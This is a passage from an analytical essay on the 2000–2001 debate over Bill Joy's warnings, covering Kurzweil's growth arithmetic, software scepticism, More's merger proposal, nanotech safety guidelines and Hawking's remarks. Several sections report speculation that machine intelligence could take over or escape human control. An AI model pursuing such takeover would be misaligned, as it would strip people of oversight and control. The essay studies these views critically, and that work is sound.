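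In Kurzweil's model, W covers only knowledge of how to design and build computing devices. The model has no variable for knowledge of what software to run on them, so even if all his assumptions were right, he had derived a law only about hardware.

He also made a much broader claim. He wrote that the overall rate of technical progress doubles every decade, so that people in the twenty-first century will see about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of 2000. The sum is easy to check. If the rate in 2000 is one year of progress per year, then after t years it is 2^(t/10), and the total for the century is the integral of that:

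(10 / ln 2) × (2^10 − 1) ≈ 14,800 years.

Kurzweil's larger figure of 20,000 years can be reproduced by counting each whole decade at the rate reached only at its end: 10 × (2 + 4 + … + 1,024) = 20,460. The same shortcut gives his claim that a century of progress will take only 25 calendar years. If the rate doubles continuously instead, it takes 30. The later essay *Reinventing humanity* repeats the 20,000-year figure.

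The shortcut has little effect on the total compared with the doubling period. If the rate of progress doubles every 15 years, the century contains about 2,200 years of progress, and if it doubles every 20 years, about 900. Kurzweil also thought the acceleration was itself accelerating, which would raise the total. Defending any of these numbers requires knowing the doubling period, which is hard to establish because there is no unit for progress in general. Kurzweil used the term to mean how quickly one fundamental method replaces another, so someone measuring it has to decide which inventions count as fundamental and how much weight to give each.

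Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and pioneer of virtual reality, suspected Ray Kurzweil of choosing data points to fit his exponential curve. In *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil*, Lanier (2000) showed how a pessimist could do the same with space exploration, by listing Sputnik, Apollo, the shuttle and the recent failures on Mars, then predicting that spaceflight would wind down. He thought history contained many exponential processes that ran for a while and then hit a limit. Dinosaurs, for example, grew enormous in an arms race over size, but they did not keep growing indefinitely.

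In *One Half of an Argument*, Kurzweil (2001) answered that the trends became clearer as he added data points, and asked whether Lanier really thought a calculator from 1901 offered better value than a computer from 2001. He said that a bigger dinosaur is not necessarily a better one, but cheaper computing is always an advantage. This is a good defence of the curve for computers, since anyone can measure a calculator's speed and look up its price. It is a much weaker defence of a curve that starts with the first cells, passes through the Cambrian explosion and ends with the World Wide Web.

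The 20,000-year figure is also a poor guide to when any particular invention will arrive. A Nobel laureate on a panel, Kurzweil recounted, dismissed Joy's fears by saying that self-replicating nanotechnology was a hundred years away. Kurzweil replied that a hundred years was about right at today's rate of progress, but that acceleration would shorten that to 25 calendar years. This conversion is valid only if the laureate had assumed a constant pace and if nanotechnology speeds up as fast as technology in general.

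Even if the law is true, it gives merger no advantage over separate AI, because speeding everything up equally brings the two dates closer together without changing their order. Suppose, purely for illustration, that human-level AI needs 60 years of work at the rate of 2000 and a good brain interface needs 100. If the rate doubles every decade, AI arrives after about 24 years and the interface after about 30. The wait between them shrinks from 40 years to six, but technology makes 40 years' worth of progress at the 2000 rate in those six years, and the machines would be improving throughout.

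### Holland, Koza and Kelly

Holland objected that people understand very little about intelligence and will not get far without a better theory. He compared AI to fusion power. Governments had spent billions on fusion over five decades, and everyone agreed it would be extremely useful, but he thought progress had been poor because the theory was not good enough.

Kurzweil generally answered this kind of doubt by saying that engineers could copy a working example, the brain. They could slice and scan a frozen brain, and later scan a living one with nanobots, then work out region by region what the neurons compute. The Sun is a working example of fusion, but it has not shown engineers how to build a power station. The brain is a better model because it is small and researchers can take it apart. But a scan yields only data, and turning that data into algorithms is the theoretical work that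 Holland said was missing. Kurzweil had therefore described a way to get the theory without showing how long it would take.

A questioner at Stanford tried to separate hardware from theory by asking whether people a hundred years from now, if they knew how to make an intelligent machine, could run their program on a computer from 2000. Kurzweil and Moravec both indicated that they could not, because the computer would have too little storage and power. Linksvayer accepted the point about storage but wondered why the program would not just run very slowly. In principle it would. On a machine doing a billion operations a second, one second of human thought would take about 28 hours by Moravec's estimate of the brain's speed and nearly eight months by Kurzweil's. Nobody could debug a mind running that slowly, which is a better reason to wait for faster hardware than either man seems to have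 given.

In Koza's field, genetic programming, a computer breeds programs by mixing the successful ones. He reported that it repeatedly took about 10^15 operations, or months on ordinary PCs, to evolve a program that imitated a tiny piece of human perception or intelligence, worth perhaps a second of brain activity. He called this amount of computing a "brain second" (Linksvayer admitted he was fuzzy on the details) and regarded it as a huge barrier.

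Koza's number measures the computation needed to find a program, though it resembles the estimates of the brain's speed. Running the program afterwards may take very little computation. Kurzweil pointed out, from his experience with speech recognition, that once a machine has learned something, people can copy the result indefinitely. Billy Brown added on the extropians' list that somebody was already building a computer capable of 10^15 operations a second, for about $100 million, and that AI researchers should be able to afford that much power in a decade or so. Such a machine would complete one of Koza's brain seconds every second, and could do twenty years' worth in twenty years.

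These replies are strong if the computation needed for a large ability is the sum of what the small ones need. But searching for a program a thousand times as complicated may well take far more than a thousand times as long, and neither reply addresses this. Koza became more optimistic about computing power, at least in his own field. Koza (2010) found that the results of genetic programming had become more intricate broadly in step with the computing available, and predicted that this would continue.

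Kelly answered the symposium's question with "no way", but his reasons had little to do with speed. In the text of his talk, also titled *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?*, he argued that new species seldom replace old ones. They usually find their own niche, because inventing one is easier than taking one that is occupied. A calculator is better at arithmetic than anyone in the room, and nobody feels threatened by it. Kelly expected machines to become millions of different kinds of mind, most of them more like artificial aliens than artificial humans.

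Moravec's example of the marsupials shows that replacement sometimes happens, but Kelly said only that it was rare. Kurzweil came closer to answering Kelly when he told Lanier that hundreds of specialised AI systems already existed and that their domains were becoming broader. He also expected any machine that reached human level to pass it at once, because machines can share what they learn. If so, the niches merge and Kelly's comparison fails. If the machines stay specialised, people do not need to merge with them to survive, and both merger and the threat of Joy's robot species become less urgent.

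### Lanier and the state of software

The most detailed attack on the timetable came from inside the software business. In *One Half a Manifesto*, Lanier (2000) accepted that a computer a million times as fast as his own might be a cheap consumer product in about thirty years, but he denied that the software would be any good. He joked that when superintelligent robots were about to consume humanity, we would likely be "saved by a Windows crash". He wrote that programs become slower and more bloated as processors get faster, a kind of Moore's law in reverse.

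Lanier gave several reasons. Software is brittle and tends to fail outright instead of degrading gradually. A problem twice as large usually takes much more than twice as long to solve. Different parts of a computer improve at different rates, so the slowest becomes a bottleneck, and large programs fill up with old code that nobody dares remove. His new laptop was far faster in every respect than the one he had ten years earlier, but it had to run overnight to index its files for searching, which the old one had done in an hour.

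Some of Lanier's colleagues hoped that a large enough neural network might have an insight and rewrite its own operating system. Lanier replied that in every known example, a system that can change quickly can change only a little. Germs, for example, adapt quickly to new drugs but would need a very long time to evolve into owls. He had worked on evolving software himself, and he thought that over a decade of such research had produced some impressive isolated results but had not improved software in general.

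The laptop is Lanier's weakest example. The new machine took longer because it had far more to index, and Kurzweil was right that functionality grows to fill whatever computing power people have. He invited Lanier to try doing real work on a fifteen-year-old PC. He also named complex programs that rarely fail, such as those that land aircraft and monitor patients in intensive care.

At Stanford, Kurzweil had said that something like Moore's law also applied to software. Linksvayer was eager to hear why, but when Holland asked, Kurzweil mentioned only better development tools. By July 2001, Kurzweil had estimated that the productivity of software development doubles about every six years, while the value for money of processors doubles in about one. As evidence, he said that three or four of his programmers could do in a few months what a team of a dozen or more had needed at least a year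 to do 25 years earlier. That is roughly a twelvefold gain, or a doubling every seven years, which is reasonably close to his estimate.

Accepting those rates also means conceding that software improves far more slowly than hardware. In twenty years, hardware improves about a million times and programmers become ten times as productive. Kurzweil's speech recognition example looks more impressive, since $5,000 bought a 1,000-word vocabulary in 1985 and $50 bought 100,000 words in 2000. But the hardware had also improved enormously, the price of a program falls when more people buy it, and he rated the accuracy only as "poor", "fair" and "good".

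Kurzweil corrected Lanier's account of his dates. He still expected cheap enough hardware by 2020, but the software only around 2030. The Singularity, which he defined here as the time when nonbiological intelligence dominates, would follow in perhaps 2040 or 2050. He estimated that programmers would become only about 28 times as productive between 2001 and 2030. Ordinary software progress was therefore not enough to support his forecast, which relied instead on reverse engineering the brain.

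Kurzweil's best evidence was the work of Lloyd Watts, who had modelled more than a dozen of the brain's auditory regions in software. A speech recogniser that used Watts's model as its front end could pick out one speaker against background noise, which no such system had done before. Kurzweil thought it conservative to expect detailed models of all the brain's several hundred regions within thirty years. If the work took that long, the models would be finished in 2031, too late to turn them into a mind by 2030. Watts had also started near the ear, a favourable place because a researcher can control the input there and has a fair idea of what the neurons are for.

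Kurzweil argued that the job was smaller than it looked because the brain's initial design cannot be very complex. He estimated that the human genome, with the repetitions removed, holds 23 million bytes, less than Microsoft Word. Six months earlier, he had put the brain's design at about 100 million bytes. But a short set of instructions can be very hard to discover, and the genome works only inside living cells. The brain also needs years of experience to finish developing.

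Kurzweil called the attitude of people like Lanier "engineer's pessimism". He gave the example of biochemists in 1985 who had just spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of the genome and expected the rest to take centuries, but the project finished within its fifteen-year schedule. This is a fair warning against judging a field by its current difficulties. It supports Kurzweil's forecasts for scanning brains much better than his forecasts for understanding them, since the biochemists knew what they were looking for and only needed to read it faster.

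Lanier thought that Moore's law could not overcome all these problems without unforeseen intellectual achievements. If the forecasts had any credibility at all, he said, the most important question for the future of mankind was whether software is inherently unwieldy. Kurzweil agreed that hardware was not enough, but believed he could foresee the achievements needed.

### Dertouzos and other doubters

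Michael Dertouzos, who ran MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science, rejected relinquishment because he thought nobody could predict where technologies lead. In *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*, an exchange of letters, Kurzweil also rejected it, and the two agreed that ethical guidelines, regulation and surveillance would help manage the dangers. They disagreed about the forecasts. Dertouzos granted that the number of transistors would keep growing for a while, but said that people's use of them was "where exponential change stops". He asked whether word processors had helped anyone write better than Socrates or Lao Tzu. His laboratory's systems understood spoken English and Mandarin only when the topic was the weather or airline flights, and he refused to call them intelligent. He thought nobody had any basis for asserting that machine intelligence would or would not come.

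Dertouzos was replying to a letter from Kurzweil, who had objected to a column in which Dertouzos doubted that faster chips would become smarter, let alone replicate themselves. Kurzweil argued that technology does not have to reach human intelligence to be dangerous. He noted that computer viruses replicate despite being unintelligent, and he expected engineered biological viruses to follow before long. This argument strongly supports Joy's fear of plagues, but it does not support Kurzweil's own date for human-level AI, about which Dertouzos replied only that we don't know. Kurzweil did address the limits of human users in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, where he argued that unenhanced people clearly could not keep up with accelerating technology and so would have to change as well.

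George Gilder, who ran the conference where Joy met Kurzweil, and Richard Vigilante attacked Joy from the political right in *The American Spectator* in 2001. They too opposed relinquishment and did not believe in the dangers it was meant to prevent. Kurzweil again agreed with them in opposing relinquishment, but agreed with Joy that the technologies were feasible.

At a conference at Carnegie Mellon in October 2000, Kurzweil repeated that machines would be as intelligent as humans by 2030. According to Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligentsia* (2000), the roboticist Raj Reddy said that none of the predictions of Joy, Kurzweil or Moravec would come true, because society would not invest billions of dollars in robots that exceed human abilities. In his model, Kurzweil assumed the opposite, that spending on computing grows exponentially as computers become more useful. Joy's friend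 David Gelernter, whom Kaczynski had injured, thought a computer would never think until somebody worked out how to make it hallucinate. The magazine noted that Herbert Simon, who also spoke that day, had predicted in 1965 that by 1985 machines would do any work a human can do.

### If the software is late

Slow progress in software would delay both Joy's dangers and Kurzweil's remedy, but probably by different amounts, because they need different software. An engineered plague doesn't require an artificial mind. Lanier expected biotechnology to face decades of expensive software trouble, with data stuck in incompatible packages. That might slow a lone attacker somewhat, but Moravec's robots cannot arrive until nearly all of the software problem is solved.

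Kurzweil expected the nanobots for merger by about 2030, largely because machines were shrinking. He estimated that they shrank by a factor of 5.6 in each dimension per decade. Over thirty years, that would reduce a device one millimetre across to about six thousandths of a millimetre, roughly the size of a blood cell. This forecast covers only hardware, and merger would also need software to make billions of these devices work together over a wireless network inside a person's head. A software crash could save humanity from attacking robots, but a crash in these devices could kill the person carrying them. Merger therefore needs more reliable software than an attack does. The aircraft-landing programs that Kurzweil cited had the advantage of performing a task that engineers fully understood.

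If the software for AI comes from studying the brain, as Kurzweil hoped, then a delay in understanding neurons delays both AI and the merger of humans with machines. But he told Lanier that brain reverse engineering was not the only route to AI, and in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* he described another. Engineers could train massively parallel neural networks to model language, then have the machines read all of the world's literature. He expected computers to be able to read with understanding by the second decade of the century. AI developed in a way much closer to this second route, and a machine built that way can become very capable while its makers learn almost nothing about how to connect it to a brain.

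If Holland was right that the missing ingredient is a theory of intelligence, uploading might work before anyone can design a mind, because a brute-force copy of a brain needs no such theory. Of the ways the sceptics might have been right, this is the most favourable to merger. The least favourable is that the pathogens arrive on schedule and everything else is late, because people would then have to survive Joy's plague with the brains and bodies they already have.

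## Replies to Joy in 2000: reject relinquishment, absorb the machines

Max More mostly accepted Joy's timetable but objected to his remedy, and offered merging with the machines as a better way to survive them. His essay for the Extropy Institute, *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), is dated 7 May. Eleven days later he announced it to the press as part of a joint rebuttal. In *Extropy Institute responds to Bill Joy* (2000), he named Kurzweil and the artist Natasha Vita-More as allies, along with "a growing roster of transhumanist thinkers".

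### More's case against relinquishment

More's first objection was that relinquishment cannot work. Joy had written about what might follow if people could agree as a species, but More replied that six billion people would never agree to give up technologies that promised enormous medical, material and military benefits. Governments had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which are terrifying and relatively easy to detect, and he saw no way to stop every company and hidden group from working on nanotechnology. He argued that enforcing a ban by coercion would only turn a utopian fantasy into a dystopia.

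The nuclear example is less one-sided than More suggested. About eight countries had nuclear weapons in 2000, 55 years after the first test, so controls had not stopped the spread but had probably slowed it a good deal. That might be enough for anyone who wants a few decades to prepare a defence. More thought a partial ban would be worse than none, because only responsible people would obey it. He wanted open societies to speed up their research instead, so that they would understand nanotechnological defences and know how to deactivate engineered pathogens before somebody attacked. But faster research in an open society also helps attackers, who can copy what it publishes. Joy had used the same argument to defend the American decision to abandon biological weapons.

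Brown and Duguid (2000), the chief scientist of Xerox and a researcher at Berkeley, had already questioned an assumption that Joy and More shared. In *The Industry Standard* on 13 April, they wrote that Joy could see the technological juggernaut clearly but could not see any controls on it. They argued that this did not make it uncontrollable, and thought he had left society out of his forecast. If they were right, More was wrong to treat a global agreement as the only kind of restraint worth discussing.

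More's second objection was that relinquishment is unethical. He compared Joy's reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which believing in God requires little sacrifice and might bring an infinite reward, so it is the best bet whatever the evidence. Relinquishment is worthwhile if d × L > C, where L is the loss from human extinction, d is the amount by which relinquishment lowers the probability of extinction, and C is the harm from doing without the technologies. More thought d was practically zero for a global ban and negative for a partial one. He called ageing and death the "serial extinction of humanity", and he thought C was immense because billions of people would go on suffering from diseases that the technologies could cure.

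This last point can be roughly quantified. A little over 50 million of the world's six billion people died in 2000, or nearly 1 per cent. If only people already alive count, and the technologies would end death altogether, getting them a year earlier would justify nearly one extra percentage point of extinction risk. If a ban delayed them by thirty years, about a quarter of the population would die in the meantime, which is not far below the 30 to 50 per cent chance of extinction that Linksvayer thought he heard Joy give at Stanford. Counting future generations shifts the comparison heavily in Joy's favour, because people who die of old age can leave descendants.

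If L is large enough, even a small positive d justifies relinquishment, so most of the ethical objection depends on the claim that relinquishment cannot work. The exception is More's argument that even if relinquishment improved the odds of survival, it might not be the most ethical choice for people who value knowledge and progress. Joy had quoted Nietzsche on the dangers of pursuing truth at any price, and More replied, fairly, that Nietzsche welcomed the danger. A person may reasonably take that sort of risk alone, but More was recommending it for everybody, including the many people who would presumably put survival first.

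### Absorbing the machines

More proposed that humanity treat machine intelligence the way he thought Microsoft and Cisco treated disruptive innovations, a strategy known as "embrace and extend". He considered it unrealistic to try to prevent non-biological intelligence and argued that people should extend themselves to incorporate it. He expected no conflict between humans and machines, because the machines would "become part of us". He also thought that the more quickly and continuously people absorbed advances in computing, the smaller the risk of a runaway would be.

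This is the plainest form of the merger reply, and it rests on a premise More did not state, that people can absorb the advances about as fast as the machines improve. Suppose it takes five years to turn a new computer into a safe implant, and computers double in power every year, as Kurzweil believed they were beginning to do. The newest computer will then always be 32 times as powerful as the one in a person's head, so people could absorb every advance and still never catch up. The comparison with business has the same weakness, since a dominant company can take over a newcomer only while the newcomer is small enough.

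More also used "absorption" for two different processes. In one, organisations make computers part of their work, and in the other, computers, sensors and displays are connected directly to people's bodies. The first, economic kind can go as fast as the machines improve, because a company can buy each new model. But it leaves human minds much as they were, and it is how Kaczynski expected people to drift into dependence on machines. A direct connection to the brain might make a machine part of somebody, but it requires surgery or nanobots, and an understanding of what neurons' signals mean. More's reply needed a single process that was as fast as economic absorption and gave the protection of a direct connection.

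His argument against bans also counts against merging. If six billion people will not all agree to give up AI, they will not all agree to merge with it either, and one group that builds an independent superintelligence is enough to bring back the conflict between humans and machines. More partly recognised this and called for preventative measures against rogue AIs, though he did not describe any. He may have felt little urgency, since he remarked that AI seemed to move further away with every step towards it. Someone who believes that can easily assume that people will have time to absorb whatever comes.

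More hoped that enhancement would make people better as well as cleverer. He thought people who learned to refine their own emotions could "debug human nature" and resist the corruption that comes with power. This addresses Vinge's worry that amplified humans would keep their evolved competitiveness. But it would do little about Joy's murderous loner, who is unlikely to choose such a change, and a brain implant would not protect anyone from an engineered plague. More declined to discuss genetic engineering because he considered it an insignificant danger compared with nanotechnology and runaway AI, although plagues had been Joy's main subject at Stanford five weeks earlier.

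### Did Joy ignore Kurzweil's scenario?

More complained that although Joy had read Kurzweil's book, he "never discusses" its scenario, in which people gradually augment themselves until they are superhumanly intelligent. More said Joy cited only Moravec on superintelligent machines, perhaps because Moravec's view was the most frightening.

Taken literally, the charge is false. Joy began his essay with Kurzweil's idea of merger, reported Hillis's opinion of it and added his own objection. Evidently More had noticed this, since he quoted Joy's phrase about fusing with robots and called Joy's comments on losing our humanity "frustratingly offhand", promising to address them in a separate response.

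A narrower version of the charge is correct. Joy never asked whether gradual augmentation would stop the machines from overtaking people, and More cared about augmentation because of that possibility.

More accused Joy of not doing the reading, but he was careless himself in places. He wrote that a conversation between Kurzweil and Moravec had set off Joy's fears, but the man talking with Kurzweil in the bar was Searle. He also saw no sign that Joy had read anyone who had devoted themselves to these issues, although Joy had relied on Drexler's *Engines of Creation* for his discussion of nanotechnology.

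### The July issue of *Wired*

*Wired* gave about ten pages of its July issue to responses from 85 of Joy's readers. *Responses to Joy in Wired*, a message sent to the extropians' mailing list on 14 June 2000, reported that most were favourable, which disappointed its writer. The novelist Bruce Sterling strongly approved of a technologist going public with a moral crisis and a personal confession. The publisher Tim O'Reilly wished that Joy's words would move political leaders. The message predicted that every interest group would soon demand that somebody relinquish something.

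One reader, Davies, disputed the forecast in *Letters to the Editor*, writing that much of the most advanced AI research did not even tax existing computers, and that the bottleneck was people's understanding of intelligence. Holland had said something similar at Stanford, but Davies added useful evidence. If researchers were not using all the computing power they already had, a million times more would not by itself give them an intelligent robot by 2030.

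In a short comment, Vinge welcomed Kurzweil's idea that relinquishment could be more or less fine-grained, but warned that kinds requiring "nonrelinquished enforcement" are probably bad. He did not elaborate, but an example is easy to imagine. If governments banned nanobots and only nanobots could detect other nanobots, the police would have to keep the machines that everyone else had given up. Somebody might steal them, and their owners would have great power over everybody else. Nuclear inspectors do not have this problem, because they can detect radioactive material without having nuclear weapons. Joy's proposal to extend verification to cyberspace might well have it, if inspectors needed powerful AI to search the world's computers.

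A few hours after the message about *Wired*, the programmer Hal Finney answered on the list that Joy should not have lumped three technologies together. With nanotechnology, Finney mainly feared misuse. He thought accidents would probably be limited in scale, because machines that can replicate are relatively bulky and slow, so most nanotechnology would not replicate. With biotechnology, he worried most about accidents, since organisms replicate anyway and a mistake could spread widely. Biological weapons might be an even greater danger, but they were not new. With AI, he saw the problem as "the subtle challenge" of living in a world where humans may not be the most intelligent entities, rather than as replication or misuse.

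Finney probably dismissed replication too quickly in the case of AI. A program is much easier to copy than a bacterium, and Joy had first encountered self-replication on computer networks. Even so, Finney's distinctions clarify the dispute more than most of the published replies do. Merging with machines answers the danger Finney associated with AI, but it would offer almost no protection against an accident in a biology laboratory. Giving up particular designs might work against replicators, but it is hard to say which designs people would have to give up to remain the most intelligent beings.

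### Kurzweil and fine-grained relinquishment

In the best-known rebuttal, *Promise and Peril*, an article for *Interactive Week* dated 23 October, Kurzweil (2000) began by largely agreeing with Joy. He wrote that he had helped bring the dangers to Joy's attention and often ended up defending Joy against people who thought the technologies were not feasible. By his account, they both believed that technology should progress and that people should be actively concerned with its dark side. They disagreed about the "granularity" of relinquishment.

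Kaczynski wanted people to renounce all technology, and Joy wanted them to abandon whole fields, such as nanotechnology. Kurzweil wanted them to give up only specific dangerous designs within a field. He called this fine-grained relinquishment and had been recommending it for months. Max More had credited him with the idea in May, and Kurzweil had set it out again in *Wired*'s July issue.

Kurzweil argued against abandoning whole fields because their benefits and risks are deeply entangled. The biotechnology that might cure cancer will also let a routine laboratory create a pathogen more destructive than an atomic bomb. He quoted an unnamed observer who argued that medicine cannot advance without chemistry, physics, computer science and a rich economy, so nobody can throw out the bad parts of technology and keep only the good. He identified the observer as Kaczynski only after the quotation,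 as he had in his book, which Joy had read. Kurzweil agreed with Kaczynski that the benefits and risks were entangled but disagreed about whether the benefits were worth the risks.

The quotation is a problem for Kurzweil's own proposal, because giving up dangerous designs while keeping the field is an attempt to throw out the bad parts and keep the good. To be consistent, he has to hold that dangerous designs can be separated from useful ones even though the knowledge behind them cannot. That is plausible for nanotechnology. Jacobstein (2006), in *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, argued that factories could build things from molecules without autonomous replicators, which are machines that carry the equipment and instructions to copy themselves. Manufacturers would lose little by giving these up, but genetic engineers cannot give up replicators because the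 organisms they work with all replicate.

Kurzweil also argued that abandoning broad fields would drive them underground, leaving terrorists and other irresponsible people with a monopoly on the expertise. His point about entanglement weakens this argument a little, because a hidden laboratory should make slow progress if advanced technology depends on a rich economy and many other sciences. The laboratory could still succeed if the ban had stopped everyone else from preparing a defence. Whether a ban helps depends on whether it slows secret development more than it slows work on defences, and Kurzweil did not estimate either effect.

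In his *Wired* response, quoted in *Responses to Joy in Wired*, Kurzweil said that fine-grained relinquishment would not solve the problems by itself but would allow more time to develop defensive technologies. This is close to Joy's reasoning about biological weapons. In October, Kurzweil added regulators, technological "immune" responses and computer-assisted surveillance to the list of protections. He noted that intelligence agencies already used automated word spotting to monitor telephone calls. Vinge's warning about enforcement therefore applies to Kurzweil's programme as well as Joy's.

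### Safety by design: the Foresight guidelines

Kurzweil took his main example of fine-grained relinquishment from the Foresight Institute, an organisation founded by Drexler that worked on the benefits and dangers of nanotechnology. Drexler, Merkle and others had met in Monterey in February 1999, more than a year before Joy's essay, to draft safety guidelines for the field. The institute announced the first public version on 14 June in *Foresight Publishes Guidelines for Development of Nanotechnology* (2000).

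The most important rule is that artificial replicators must not be able to replicate in a natural, uncontrolled environment. The Foresight Institute suggested making a device depend on an artificial fuel or "vitamin" that does not exist in nature, or giving it a built-in termination date. It also suggested encrypting any description the device carried of how to make itself, so that any copying error would scramble the blueprint. This would prevent the device from evolving, because evolution requires errors that leave the offspring slightly different but still able to work.

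The broadcast architecture, which Merkle had brought up at Stanford, removes the description from the device. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) explains that living things and the assembler Drexler proposed in 1986 both carry a complete set of plans for themselves. In the broadcast architecture, one central computer keeps the plans and sends instructions to many tiny constructors, for example as changes in pressure. The book also describes an early version by Merkle, in which the constructors can barely do more than obey a command such as moving an arm one nanometre to the left. A long enough sequence of commands would make a constructor build another constructor or some useful product. The constructors stop working if the commands stop, and Freitas and Merkle called the arrangement "inherently safe" because no constructor can function on its own.

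Kurzweil wrote that the broadcast architecture is impossible in the biological world, and that this was one way nanotechnology could be made safer than biotechnology. Freitas and Merkle think cells already use it. A cell's nucleus sends out messenger molecules, and up to ten million ribosomes follow their instructions to build proteins. Both claims can be true, because the nucleus and the ribosomes are inside the same cell. The cell takes its plans with it wherever it goes, so nobody can end an epidemic by switching off a transmitter. Kurzweil hoped nanotechnology would eventually replace DNA and supply cells with their codes, so that the broadcast architecture would work for them too.

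These precautions are much better at preventing accidents than attacks. An attacker can leave out the encryption and give each machine its own onboard computer. Jacobstein conceded that a determined and sophisticated group could, with considerable difficulty, engineer a replicator able to spread in the natural environment. The central computer is also a tempting target, especially if it controls machines inside people's brains.

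The Foresight Institute did not endorse a treaty, arguing that a 99.99 per cent effective ban would leave the technology to the 0.01 per cent who evaded it. But people who would ignore a ban would also ignore voluntary guidelines, and one researcher in ten thousand should take much longer to develop the technology than the other 9,999 would have. Guidelines are better than a ban only if the people who follow them use the technology to build defences in time.

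### Computer viruses as a test case

Kurzweil's one piece of evidence that defence can keep up with self-replicating attackers was the history of computer viruses. When they first appeared, people feared they would become sophisticated enough to destroy the networks they spread through. An "immune system" evolved in response, and by Kurzweil's estimate the damage was far less than 0.1 per cent of the benefit people got from computers and networks. He expected critics to object that computer viruses do not kill anyone, but he thought this strengthened his case, because people are more willing to release a virus that is not deadly and less worried about defending against it. He argued that they would respond far more intensely to a lethal replicator.

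Joy feared the worst case, and the average damage over many years is a poor guide to it. Defences against computer viruses often begin after some machines are infected. Analysts get a copy of the virus and distribute a cure over the same network. The ILOVEYOU worm, which appeared three days before the date on More's essay, reached millions of computers within days. Victims with backups could restore their files, but people who catch a lethal disease have no backup. Defenders can copy a software fix as quickly as attackers can copy a virus, but they have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to people.

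Kurzweil was probably right that fewer people would release something lethal, and that governments would spend much more on stopping them. But fewer attackers would make attacks rarer but no less deadly, and Joy believed a few disturbed people out of millions would be enough. The extra spending helps only if it comes before the attack, when the danger is still easy to dismiss.

### Merger left out, and Joy's insurance proposal

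Kurzweil listed intelligent robots as a third danger, for anyone who survived the pathogens and the nanobots. He asked who could say that the robots would "remain reliably friendly to mere humans", but did not answer. His specific safeguards all dealt with replicators or malicious people, and he named no kind of AI that researchers should refuse to build. He also did not say that people would merge with the robots, although he had said so to Joy in the hotel bar and in his book. Perhaps he saw merger as inevitable rather than as a policy to recommend. In these exchanges, More was the one who argued that merger would keep people safe. Kurzweil's reply, the most famous one to Joy, did not make that argument.

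Joy meanwhile helped with the more modest approach. In the same month that More complained that the Extropy Institute had never heard from Joy, the Foresight Institute invited him to discuss a draft of its guidelines. His suggestions included requiring nanotechnology developers to carry insurance, which fits the strict corporate liability he had proposed at Stanford. Insurers would have to estimate each project's risk and charge accordingly, making dangerous work expensive without anyone having to draw up a list of forbidden knowledge. The milder version that the institute published in June proposes insurance discounts for organisations that certify their compliance, and mentions compulsory insurance only as one way to enforce later versions.

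Insurance would give companies a reason to prevent accidents small enough for an insurer to cover. It would not address the dangers that prompted Joy's essay, because no one would be left to collect after human extinction, and a lone attacker would not buy insurance.

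## Whether merged humans could keep pace: Hawking, Kurzweil and Joy in 2001

More's plan to absorb the machines could work only if people absorbed them as fast as the machines improved, but he gave no figures for either speed. In September 2001 the Cambridge physicist Stephen Hawking told the German news magazine *Focus* that computers double in speed and memory every 18 months, whereas anyone who alters human genes has to wait about 18 years to see the effect. He therefore wanted people to connect their brains directly to computers, though several newspapers reported that he wanted them to change their DNA.

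### What Hawking told *Focus*

*Focus* had asked Hawking which was more likely to follow mankind, robots with superior artificial intelligence or a genetically engineered "super race" with better brains. This may be why he began with genes. *Hawking misquoted on computers taking over* (Angelica, 2001) gives the English wording that he later supplied. He said that genetic engineering would make human DNA more complex and "improve the human race", but slowly, because each change would take about 18 years to show its effect. Computers, by contrast, doubled their speed and memory every 18 months, and he saw "a real danger that computers will develop intelligence, and take over". He concluded that "we urgently need to develop direct connections to the brain", so that computers would add to human intelligence rather than oppose it.

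The news reports reversed this. *Physicist Warns Humans About A.I.* (Associated Press, 2001) opened with the claim that humans would have to improve themselves through genetic engineering to compete, and left the brain connection until the end. *Hawking* (Carrell, 2001), published in The Independent under a headline about "GM people", presented the connection as an alternative to genetic engineering. In *Alter our DNA or robots will take over, warns Hawking*, published in The Observer, Paton Walsh (2001) left out the 18 years and wrote that computers doubled their performance every month. He also quoted Sue Mayer of the campaign group GeneWatch, who called it naive to think that genetic engineering would keep us ahead of computers. She meant this as a rebuke, although Hawking had said nearly the same thing.

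Kurzweil's website, KurzweilAI, had repeated the story. The site asked Hawking for his original words and published a correction, which its editor, Amara Angelica, sent to the extropians' mailing list on 14 September. Angelica blamed the error on translation from English into German and back.

Translation probably explains some of it. The Associated Press and The Independent both quote Hawking as saying that we should follow the genetic road "if we want biological systems to remain superior to electronic ones", and nothing like that appears in the wording he supplied. But translation doesn't explain why reporters led with genes, since IT World Canada worked from the same interview, kept the 18 months, the 18 years and the brain interface, and led with the danger from computers. The mistake also continued after the correction. In the Daily Telegraph of 17 October, Highfield (2001), in *Roger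 Highfield talks to Stephen Hawking about life, the universe and everything*, put it to Hawking that he thought genetically modified humans were necessary, and Hawking repeated his earlier answer almost word for word.

### Twelve doublings in a generation

Eighteen years contain 12 periods of 18 months, and 2^12 is 4,096. A child whose parents had altered its genes in 2001 would have come of age around 2019, among computers about 4,000 times as powerful as those of the year it was conceived. (At The Observer's one doubling a month, the factor would be about 10^65.)

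No plausible improvement in people would let them keep pace with computers. If each engineered generation were twice as intelligent as its parents, which is a very generous assumption, people would be 32 times as intelligent after five generations, or 90 years. In that time, computers would have doubled in power 60 times, making them about a billion billion times as powerful.

Hawking's figures measure speed and memory, though, and he inferred intelligence from them in a single sentence. Holland and Lanier had objected to that inference the previous year. If the software for an intelligent machine were not ready until 2100, genetic engineers would have five generations to work with, and even a slow method might be enough to keep pace.

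The comparison is also odd because 18 months is a rate and 18 years is a delay. Engineers would not have to wait for one generation to grow up before starting on the next. They could try a new design every year, and after the first 18 years a better group of adults would appear annually. But they would have to make the later designs without knowing how the early ones had turned out. Every adult would also carry a design that was at least 18 years old. Even if genetic design improved as fast as chips, adults would always be at least 12 doublings behind the latest version.

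A computer implanted in the head would also always be some years out of date, which was a problem for More's plan. Hawking asked only for a connection to a computer, which could sit on a desk. Its owner could replace it every year and keep the same electrodes. This is an advantage over changing genes, and over More's idea of putting the machines inside people. The difficulty is then the connection, which has to carry enough information to make the combination more than a person using a computer. Hawking did not say how much information that would take.

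### Kurzweil's reply

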